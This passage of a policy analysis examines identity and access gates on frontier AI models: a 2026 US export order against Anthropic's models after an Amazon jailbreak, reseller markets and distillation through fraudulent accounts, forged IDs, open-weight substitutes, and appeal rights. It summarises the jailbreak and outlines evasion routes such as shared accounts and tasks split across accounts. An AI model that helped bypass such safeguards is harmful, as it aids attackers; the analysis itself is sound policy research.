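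This is a better explanation for the lack of a nationality check on the first night than in the third week. Anthropic already had a contract with Persona, and could perhaps have offered Fable to Americans willing to upload a passport. It hasn't explained why it didn't. It called the order a misunderstanding and may have expected to settle the matter quickly, which would have made a new check a waste of effort.

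Officials may not have minded the total shutdown, since they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models earlier that day and it had refused. Export law let them restrict only foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't apply a nationality rule, so the order had the same effect as a withdrawal. The letter doesn't show whether Lutnick intended this.

### The government's reasons and the experts' objections

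David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos.

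In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, about the decision. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

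Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had 76 signatures by the Monday morning, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

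Neither is a complete outsider, since Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and Stamos works for an AI security company. But other researchers with the report could test their claim by giving the same prompts to other models, as Anthropic did. The government, by contrast, has not published its evaluation. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, the government had also told its main AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its findings.

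The signatories wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. These claims are in tension, though both can be true if Fable was better on long, difficult jobs but no better on Amazon's examples. Still, the closer the alternatives were in ability, the less defenders lost.

Nationality was also a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones. The order didn't exclude American criminals, and a jailbreak works as well for them as for foreign ones. The rule makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, and Axios reports that they were concerned about Chinese access. But Anthropic was already trying to keep out users in adversary countries, and a spy agency that could evade those controls could probably also use an American's identity.

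### Access by approved list

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter granting permission, which also exempts the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the order. The new terms were far easier to enforce, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to, rather than each user's nationality.

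According to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), the list covered more than 100 US companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards. A list can work for a specialist model with a hundred customers, but not for one meant for the general public.

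OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and, at the government's request, released it only to approved customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports roughly 20 such customers. Membership of OpenAI's own Trusted Access for Cyber programme was not enough to get access. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer.

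OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, since it wanted to sell the model. It complied anyway, hoping this would lead to a wider release within weeks.

The request was not backed by an export order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI had just seen the government bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use the voluntary system.

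Lutnick lifted the controls on both Claude models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day without a nationality check. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to the older Opus 4.8.

Approval for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took a little longer. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government cleared the model on 7 July. OpenAI released it to the public two days later.

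### Who went without, and for how long

| Who was shut out | Model | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July, almost 19 days |
| US organisations later put on the approved list | Mythos 5 | About two weeks |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | About two weeks |
| Project Glasswing partners outside the United States | Mythos 5 | From 12 June until at least 9 July |
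| Everyone except about 20 customers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days |

The date in the fourth row comes from Quartz (2026), which reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still limited to a small group of American organisations. Foreign defenders therefore waited longest. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries to look for vulnerabilities. The order did not cover that model, so those institutions may have been able to keep using it.

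Security researchers outside the approved groups had less access to lose, because most had never had Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* points out that the "vetted defenders" did not include independent researchers or the programmes that receive their reports of software flaws. These researchers lost Fable, which already refused much of their work, and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

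Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could request a licence, but excluded users had no way to apply for access themselves. Legion, an American legal-technology company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked who in the administration could restore access and by what criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" company by company.

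The government could now restrict access to the newest American models, and users could not avoid this by switching companies. It had no such control over foreign models. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon.

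## Resold accounts and false identities: evidence that gates are evaded

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but developers there can buy access from unofficial resellers for as little as a tenth of the official price. The resellers send these developers' requests through accounts they hold, which appear to belong to permitted customers elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic, the White House and Britain's cybersecurity agency all warned about this trade. Most of the evidence concerns people evading rules about where customers live and who owns their companies, and much less of it concerns people evading passport and selfie checks.

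### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies were training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude.

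The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them for MiniMax. That averages roughly 700 per account, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing repeated prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

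The three companies got their access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The network was still small compared with the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, which is roughly 570 times as many.

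Anthropic published these figures two months before it introduced its identity check, so they don't show whether the check would have stopped the campaigns. In response to the campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters had most often exploited those routes. Honest students, researchers and founders use them too, and now have more chances to fail a check.

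### The White House memo and Anthropic's securities filing

On 23 April the White House science office released a memo signed by its director, Michael Kratsios, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lawfare quotes the memo's claim that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Defense One (2026) notes that the memo doesn't name any companies. The memo's figure is about the same size as Anthropic's and may include the same accounts, so it's doubtful that the memo independently confirms Anthropic's report.

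When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it told investors that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers every kind of violation, so people using false identities could account for anywhere from almost none to most of that revenue. The estimate could also rise as Anthropic discovers violations it had missed.

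Anthropic's investor filing warns that some banned customers could return through replacement accounts. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the warning alone isn't strong evidence that this is common. But according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing also acknowledges that outsiders have already got round Anthropic's controls and that its compliance measures have not always worked. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate these failures to investors.

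### The resale market in China

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House misunderstood the market they described. Qian found resellers advertising openly on shopping sites and code-hosting pages, where developers rank them by price and reliability. The resellers' customers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology company employees. AI companies that want to distil Claude are a small part of the market. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* adds that Chinese startups and large technology firms were also getting round Anthropic's restrictions.

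Resellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. A common price is one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian gives several reasons why they can afford this:

- They resell other customers' unused allowances and collect free credit meant for new users.
- They divide one $200 subscription among several people. A subscription allows much more use than the same money would buy through the API.
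- Some accounts were bought with stolen credit cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Qian could not establish how many.
- Some resellers supply a cheaper model than the one they advertise.
- They may sell records of their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers say this is where the real profit lies, but Qian could not verify it.

Qian relies partly on informal conversations, so the evidence is stronger on advertised prices than on how resellers operate. It also doesn't show that every resold account had got past an identity check. Anthropic was asking only some users for ID, and Qian was still using Claude from mainland China without being asked. Many of the resellers' accounts had probably never been checked either.

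### One account, many users

The argument of Qian's that matters most for identity gates is that a reseller hides its customers. Suppose it sends 50 customers' requests through one verified account. Anthropic knows the name on the account but not which customer wrote a given request. If one of them is planning a cyberattack, banning the account also cuts off the other 49, and the reseller can have all 50 working again within hours. The ban therefore does little to hold the attacker accountable, which was the main advantage of knowing who owned the account.

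Qian goes further, saying that the reseller, not the American company, controls "inference", the running of the model. This overstates the reseller's control. When a reseller really does supply Claude, the requests still reach Anthropic's model, and Anthropic can refuse a dangerous one whoever sent it. Anthropic does lose much of the context, though. A person's past requests can help distinguish a security researcher from a thief, but a shared account's history mixes requests from many people. An attacker can also spread a task over several accounts so that each request looks harmless.

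Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns, so resellers don't hide everything. But those campaigns involved millions of similar requests, and a criminal who needs help with a single break-in would leave much less evidence.

### What buyers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They began with code published alongside papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same services, and identified 17 resellers and 187 papers that had relied on them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access to the official models, such as China.

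Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A buyer who gets a bad model therefore has little chance of a refund.

The researchers compared eight models from each of three popular resellers with the official versions. One test used questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, but the versions sold under that name by the three resellers each scored only about 37%.

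Despite this apparent proof, the resellers may not have swapped the model. The researchers also "fingerprinted" each model by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models. At all three resellers, the supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash most closely matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have supplied the right model with settings that made it perform badly, or they may have shared a faulty supplier. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

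There is better evidence of swapping for other models. In 11 of the 24 comparisons, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised.

| Sold as | Closest match | Number of resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small downloadable model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
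| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small downloadable model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | 2 |

Some of these mismatches may not be fraud. In four cases the closest match was a better model than the one advertised, which a cheat would have no reason to supply. The reseller might have stopped offering the older model. But in six cases the closest match was a clearly weaker model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged about 3% of honest results on six services the researchers had set up themselves, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

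Buyers may not notice a swap until they try something difficult. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions, but got 3% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o-mini got 14%. An attacker who wants a frontier model for difficult work could be cheated in the same way, which makes these swaps a small, accidental safeguard against misuse, but attackers can test what they buy and try another seller.

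Qian describes the study as an audit of 17 resellers, but Zhang and colleagues tested only three. They didn't test Claude, and they warn against applying the results to the other 14. The study is good evidence that some buyers don't get what they pay for, but it doesn't show how many.

### False and borrowed identities

False documents can be cheap as well. In 2024, 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake was selling realistic pictures of identity documents for $15, and that its reporter had used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. US prosecutors later pursued the site's operator.

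The price of a forgery matters less than how often the check accepts it. In the DHS tests, the best product accepted 0.88% of fakes and another accepted 13.8%. If $15 forgeries were accepted at the same rates, an attacker would spend on average about $1,700 to get past the first product and $110 to get past the second. Both figures assume that the attacker can keep trying, but Anthropic and OpenAI limit attempts. OnlyFake's pictures might also do worse than the forgeries DHS used, especially where the check requires a physical card and a live selfie. The case shows that almost any criminal can afford a forged picture, but not that the picture would pass Persona's check.

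Attackers can also buy or borrow accounts that real people have verified. Qian gives no price for these accounts, but mentions a comparable trade involving Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different person. Dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

People whose identities are sold in this market can be harmed long after the sale. A criminal could reuse their faces and documents to open bank accounts in their names. OpenAI's one-account rule could also lock out both these people and the victims of the Discord leak, and the mistake may be hard to correct because the company's records will show that they have already verified.

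OpenAI's hardware keys make verified accounts harder to steal, but they don't prevent a member from lending an account or running someone else's requests.

### Attackers among the customers

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the clearest official warning that attackers use resold access, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by AI agents, in which software uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the spread of free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

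Much of this software was originally meant for defenders testing their own systems. The most prominent example was Artex, which the FBI said both criminals and state-backed groups were using. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all the attacks. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but they were noisy and easy to detect.

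The warning shows that at least some attackers use resellers. It doesn't say how many do so instead of downloading a model, which companies' models they bought access to, or whether anyone had verified the accounts. An attacker who rented access to an unverified account broke the supplier's rules without facing an identity check.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell models with their safeguards bypassed, custom models, and hacking services that use AI. A customer of a hacking service doesn't need an account with an AI company.

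### What cheap resale does and does not show

Many people get round the gates cheaply, which shows that a route exists. An attacker may need only one account, and a market that supplies thousands of students can presumably supply a criminal too. This evidence alone doesn't establish that gates don't work.

But most of the students and developers in Qian's account want a good programming assistant at a price they can afford, and their success or failure in getting one is weak evidence of how attackers behave. A student may not mind that a stranger can read every request, while a criminal has good reason to worry about blackmail or a seller who talks to the police. But a ransomware group also has more money than a student and more to gain from getting in. The gate could therefore stop a larger or smaller share of attackers than of ordinary users.

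Prices don't show how well identity checks deter people either. In the trade in signing certificates, the black-market price roughly indicated how much an attack had to earn to be worthwhile. But resold Claude access costs less than the official service, so evading the rules saves the buyer money. That discount comes from shared subscriptions, stolen cards and the other practices Qian describes, not from the weakness of the identity check. Nor does it show how many people considered an anonymous reseller and decided not to risk it.

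The price of an account approved for Claude Mythos 5.2 or Daybreak Red would be a more useful figure, because their gates restrict access to the capabilities that worry the laboratories most. An approved organisation that sold its account would risk losing access, so the price might be high. Qian gives no price for such accounts, and the low price of a resold subscription to ordinary Claude is a poor guide.

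### Models that need no account

Attackers can avoid identity gates by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, owned or rented. The developer can't check users' identities, read their requests or close their accounts. Attackers can also modify the model to remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in general ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

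The larger gap for cybersecurity is consistent with an evaluation of an older Kimi model. Lawfare reports that Kimi 2.5, which came out within about two months of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. An attacker who switches to a downloadable model therefore probably loses some ability to find new flaws, which is the work that is most important to gate.

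If the gap stays at six or seven months, a gate on a new hacking capability that appears in January will have lost much of its value by August. Until then, defenders with access can find and fix flaws while most attackers lack an equally capable tool. The delay helps less if the gate has shut out the people who maintain the vulnerable software.

Identity checks may not usefully delay some attacks. A weaker open model with its safeguards removed will write a program that a stronger closed model may refuse to write. If the weaknesses are as familiar as the NCSC says, a model from last spring may be good enough.

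### The share of attackers that a gate stops

None of these companies, agencies or researchers measures the share of attackers that an identity gate stops. Counting the attackers who get through isn't enough, because the share also depends on how many would have used the model without the gate. Suppose Anthropic discovers 200 attackers using resold accounts. The gate stopped 80% of attackers if 1,000 would otherwise have used Claude, but only 20% if 250 would have.

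Attackers the gate kept out may also have switched to other models. If it kept out 800 attackers and 600 of them used a downloadable model instead, at most 200 gave up on using AI. Anthropic would see the same drop in misuse whether the 800 switched or stopped, because it sees only what happens on its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* similarly warns that the most capable attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

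Anthropic could measure part of the effect by introducing a check for a random half of the accounts that would qualify for it, then comparing later misuse in the two groups. It would have to look for attackers who moved from one group to the other, and the most dangerous capabilities might be too risky to offer half the users without a check. To find out where attackers went instead, investigators could record which model an attacker used and, if it was hosted, whether the account had passed an identity check. Records from enough break-ins would show how attackers divide between verified accounts, resellers and downloaded models, but would not include attackers who gave up.

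## How the cases compare on notice, appeal and fallback

The table compares seven gates from these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice because they run more than one kind of gate. "Unknown" means no published rule or reported case settles the point.

| Gate | Withheld | Who decides | Notice given | Reason given | What still works after refusal | How to appeal | How long it takes | Results published |
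|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft driver signing | Signatures on new drivers | Microsoft | 15 days before enforcement, then 30 days to respond; several developers report none | Often only "Rejected" | Drivers already signed | Support case | 5 days to about 12 weeks in known cases | No |
| Google's Android verification | Normal installation of apps | Google | 13 months before the first phase | Unknown | Limited accounts, the advanced flow and ADB | Unknown | Unknown | Share of installs covered, but not refusals |
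| OpenAI's organisation check | Some models and features | OpenAI, after Persona's check | Unknown | "Unable to verify" | Models the customer already had | Open to some applicants | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's Daybreak (formerly TAC) | Looser safeguards for security work | OpenAI, after Persona's check | At least a month for the hardware-key rule | Sometimes none | Standard models | Open to some applicants | Unknown | No |
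| Anthropic's account bans | Every Claude model | Anthropic | None known | Belo learned the policy but not the violation | Exporting data, deleting the account | Online form | No deadline | Bans, appeals and reversals |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 and looser safeguards | Anthropic | Not applicable to new applicants | Unknown | Fable 5.2 and other models | Apply again after seven days | Target of two days or two weeks, depending on the tier | No |
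| US order of June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 90 minutes to Anthropic, none to users | "National security", without details | Older Claude models, competitors' models | Anthropic could request a licence; users had no route | Lifted after 18 days | No |

Google gave the longest warning and left people the most ways to carry on. Anthropic's bans seem to come without warning and leave users little more than their data. Some of this is unavoidable, because a company that suspects someone of planning a cyberattack can't give them a month's notice. Missing paperwork is rarely as urgent, and a company waiting only for a passport photo loses little by sending another reminder.

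### New applicants and existing users

People who apply for something new know that a check is under way, but the company has to tell existing users. An applicant who never finishes the form is also no worse off than before, whereas a member of Microsoft's Hardware Program who did nothing lost the ability to publish driver fixes.

Existing users have usually built something that depends on their access. VeraCrypt's users relied on a bootloader that Idrassi could no longer get signed, and Belo's employees had connected Claude to their other software. Someone OpenAI turns away from Daybreak Red only misses out on the benefits they hoped to get.

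The company also knows more about an existing user than about a stranger. Microsoft could look back at years of VeraCrypt drivers. An account that has published the same well-known program for years is less risky than one opened last month, although a clean record doesn't prove honesty, since criminals have signed harmless programs to build up a reputation. Under its rule, Microsoft gave no credit for a long record. OpenAI does consider an account's age when it admits some customers without an ID check.

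The simplest way to avoid these problems is to let existing users keep the access they have, as OpenAI does when an organisation fails its check. This works only if the company is comfortable with that access. Microsoft wasn't, because existing members had submitted malicious drivers. It could still have let suspended members update drivers it had already signed, with an extra malware review, while they sorted out their documents.

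### Losing a tier and losing everything

A researcher who fails to get into Daybreak can still use OpenAI's standard models for most work, while a banned Claude user can't use any Claude model. The same misread passport can therefore cause a minor inconvenience or stop a company's work, depending on what the identity check controls access to.

The table's column on what still works makes the tiered gates look slightly better than they are. The standard model may refuse to provide an exploit that a maintainer needs to test a repair, even if it handles everything else well. For that task, a maintainer who loses the tier is about as badly off as one who loses the model entirely.

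Applying for a higher tier can also put an applicant's existing account at risk. OpenAI warns that people who try to verify more than one account may have their access blocked, and some Claude users reported bans soon after they uploaded an ID. A cautious person might reasonably decide not to apply. Companies could remove this worry by promising that a failed application won't affect existing access unless it reveals fraud.

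### Where the signing analogy fails

Software signing offers the longest record of identity checks going wrong, but it differs from model access in several ways. Most importantly, models often have substitutes. If OpenAI refuses a developer, they can send the same question to Anthropic or download a model, whereas only Microsoft can supply the signature that Windows requires on a driver.

Some businesses moved to cheaper open-weight models while Fable 5 was offline in June, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. It also reports that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They had reached that share by May, before the US order, so low prices probably explain most of it.

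The newsletter's account of AISLE, a Prague startup, is better evidence that defenders can manage without a restricted model. Using widely available and open-source models, AISLE found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws in three consecutive security releases of OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the internet depends on. But AISLE specialises in this work, and a volunteer with the same models would probably find far fewer.

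Substitutes are least useful to someone who needs the best model or has built a product around one company's model. They can also become unavailable at the same time, as nearly happened in late June, when the US government was restricting both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models.

A signed driver also keeps working without Microsoft's further involvement, so a locked-out developer's customers still have the old version. A banned Claude user has to stop at once because the model must answer each new request. This lets Anthropic admit someone and still refuse a dangerous request later, whereas Microsoft signs a driver once and doesn't decide each time whether it may run. AI companies therefore have less need to settle everything with an identity check at the start.

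Approving an attacker by mistake is harder for an AI company to undo, though. When Microsoft revokes a certificate, Windows can stop trusting malware signed with it, but banning an attacker from Claude doesn't delete an exploit Claude has already written. This is a good reason to check people before they get help with the most dangerous tasks, where a single answer could do serious harm, but a much weaker reason to demand a passport for ordinary programming.

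The cases also differ in whom a lockout harms. When a driver developer is suspended, the developer's users can't get fixes. Locking out a model user mostly harms that person and their employer. Open-source maintainers are an exception, because millions of people may be waiting for their fixes.

The experience with signing is most useful as a guide to the checks themselves. Mismatched names, support staff who can't see the right record and criminals who use other people's identities will cause similar trouble whether a company is controlling access to driver signing or to a model.

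### What the US identity guidelines require

NIST's guidelines contain detailed rules for correcting mistakes, although AI companies don't have to follow them. NIST requires a documented complaints process that lets people track their case. Staff dedicated to complaints must review the evidence impartially and ask for more if they need it. When software handles a complaint, a person must be available to override the result. Cases must be resolved "expeditiously", but NIST sets no specific deadline. It lists the average time to resolve a complaint among its measures of how well a system works.

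OpenAI's refusal to override results by hand appears to conflict with these NIST rules. The rules deal with impostors by guarding against fraud in the complaints process, and they do not rule out overrides.

In a companion volume, NIST recommends offering a trusted referee to people whom the normal check can't handle, such as people with disabilities, victims of identity theft and people who can't obtain the usual documents. The referee is a trained person who can weigh unusual evidence in person or on a video call. A referee may accept additional papers when a name doesn't quite match, which would have helped the developer whom Microsoft rejected over "Tom" and "Thomas". The referee must also record the reasons for any refusal, so that a later reviewer has more than a failed scan to consider.

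Two of the volume's other rules would help people who run into OpenAI's limit of one account per person. If a checker searches its stored faces for duplicates, a person must review any match before the checker rejects the applicant. The checker must also notify everyone who passes, at an address or phone number it has confirmed, and explain how to dispute the result. If that notice reached a victim of the Discord leak rather than the impostor, the victim could learn that someone else had used their passport.

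These rules cover only mistakes about identity, so they wouldn't help the customers whom OpenAI refused after Persona had confirmed their IDs.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people stronger rights against the services it covers. Under Article 17, when a company that hosts users' material suspends an account because that material was illegal or broke its terms, it must state the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. If the article had applied to Belo's suspension, Anthropic would have had to identify the violation.

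Article 20 requires companies to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The company doesn't have to accept the body's decision, but generally pays its fees if the company loses.

Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover most of an AI service, because they apply only to online platforms, which store users' material and distribute it to the public. A private conversation with Claude isn't distributed in this way. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai are covered and describes blocking illegal web addresses in search. The report doesn't deal with developers who use Claude through the API. The articles are even less likely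 to cover failed identity checks, because the company is objecting to a document and not to anything the user has written or shared.

A 2019 EU regulation comes closer to what Idrassi needed. It requires platforms to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending their access altogether, with exceptions such as repeated violations. It also requires all but small platforms to run a free complaints process. But it covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. That includes Google Play, but probably not Microsoft's driver portal or the AI companies' APIs.

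Even this limited protection may disappear. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a package of changes to EU digital law that would repeal the 2019 regulation. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, this is because the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have superseded it. But they have only partly superseded its rules on notice. The Digital Services Act lets a company give its reasons on the day a suspension takes effect, so businesses could lose the 30 days' warning.

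The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, also borrows some of its definitions from the 2019 regulation. Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act before repealing the 2019 regulation. The proposal is meant to avoid this by keeping provisions that other laws refer to until legislators amend those laws, or until the end of 2032 at the latest, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an AI-written legislation tracker. The repeal was still pending on 21 October 2026, when member states agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026).

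European data protection law may offer broader help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. A failed selfie check that leaves a developer without a livelihood might qualify, though a court could decide that losing access to a chatbot is not significant enough. BILL lists Article 22 among the articles the package would change.

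### Vouching as another way in

A better appeals process won't help maintainers who work under a pseudonym, because they don't want to submit an ID. An AI company could instead ask someone it trusts to vouch for them.

NIST already recommends a form of vouching, in which an "applicant reference" can confirm a person's identity or circumstances when documents are missing. The reference must pass a check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the checker records who vouched for whom. This establishes who the applicant is, but an AI company deciding whether to provide a security tool would care more about what the applicant does. An open-source foundation may know that better than a passport office.

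Suppose the maintainer of a widely used library calls herself nightowl. The foundation that hosts the library knows which private key has signed its releases for six years. It asks her to sign a message with that key, then tells Anthropic that the applicant maintains the library. Anthropic never learns her name, but if she misuses her access, it can cut her off and inform the foundation. She could lose her position in the project as well as her account, so she has a strong reason to behave.

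AI companies already use foundations to distribute money. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Vouching for people would be a larger responsibility than awarding grants, because a mistake may help an attacker rather than just waste some money.

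### Akrites as a possible voucher

One candidate is Akrites, a project that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to coordinate repairs to important open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are founding members. Akrites plans to pass reports of flaws to maintainers confidentially, and to maintain critical packages that nobody else looks after.

After handling a dozen reports with nightowl, Akrites's staff would know that she controls the library and repairs it responsibly. Its founding members could all agree to accept Akrites's confirmation of this, so she would not have to persuade each AI company separately.

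Akrites has not offered to do this. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the project's technology chief, Christopher Robinson, as saying that its sole mission is to coordinate reports. The project received thousands of reports in its first two months, about 30% of them duplicates, so its staff may not have time to assess people as well.

A list that every AI company accepted would also create a new risk that all of them would refuse someone Akrites had wrongly left off. Similarly, two laboratories that use Persona can both have trouble verifying the same passport. Akrites would need its own appeals process, and the companies would need to keep other routes to access open.

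Maintainers may benefit more from Akrites' existing work than from a recommendation. Each member must contribute one to ten engineers, who can help a maintainer repair a flaw without giving her a restricted model. Varun Badhwar, the head of founding member Endor Labs, says that developers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. His company sells security software, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but if his figure is roughly right, many projects probably need help with repairs more than another tool for finding flaws.

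### Favour to the well connected

Informal vouching has already helped some people. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games helped bring VeraCrypt's suspension to the attention of a senior Microsoft executive, while less prominent developers kept opening support tickets. The application form that goes with OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* asks organisations about their relationship with OpenAI. The question may only be about whether they are already customers, but it could favour applicants the company knows.

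A formal vouching system would be fairer than relying on famous friends, but it would still favour people who attend conferences, write good English and get on with the leaders of their project. A talented newcomer may know nobody who can vouch for them. Punishing people who vouch for the wrong person would make them more careful, but also less willing to vouch for strangers.

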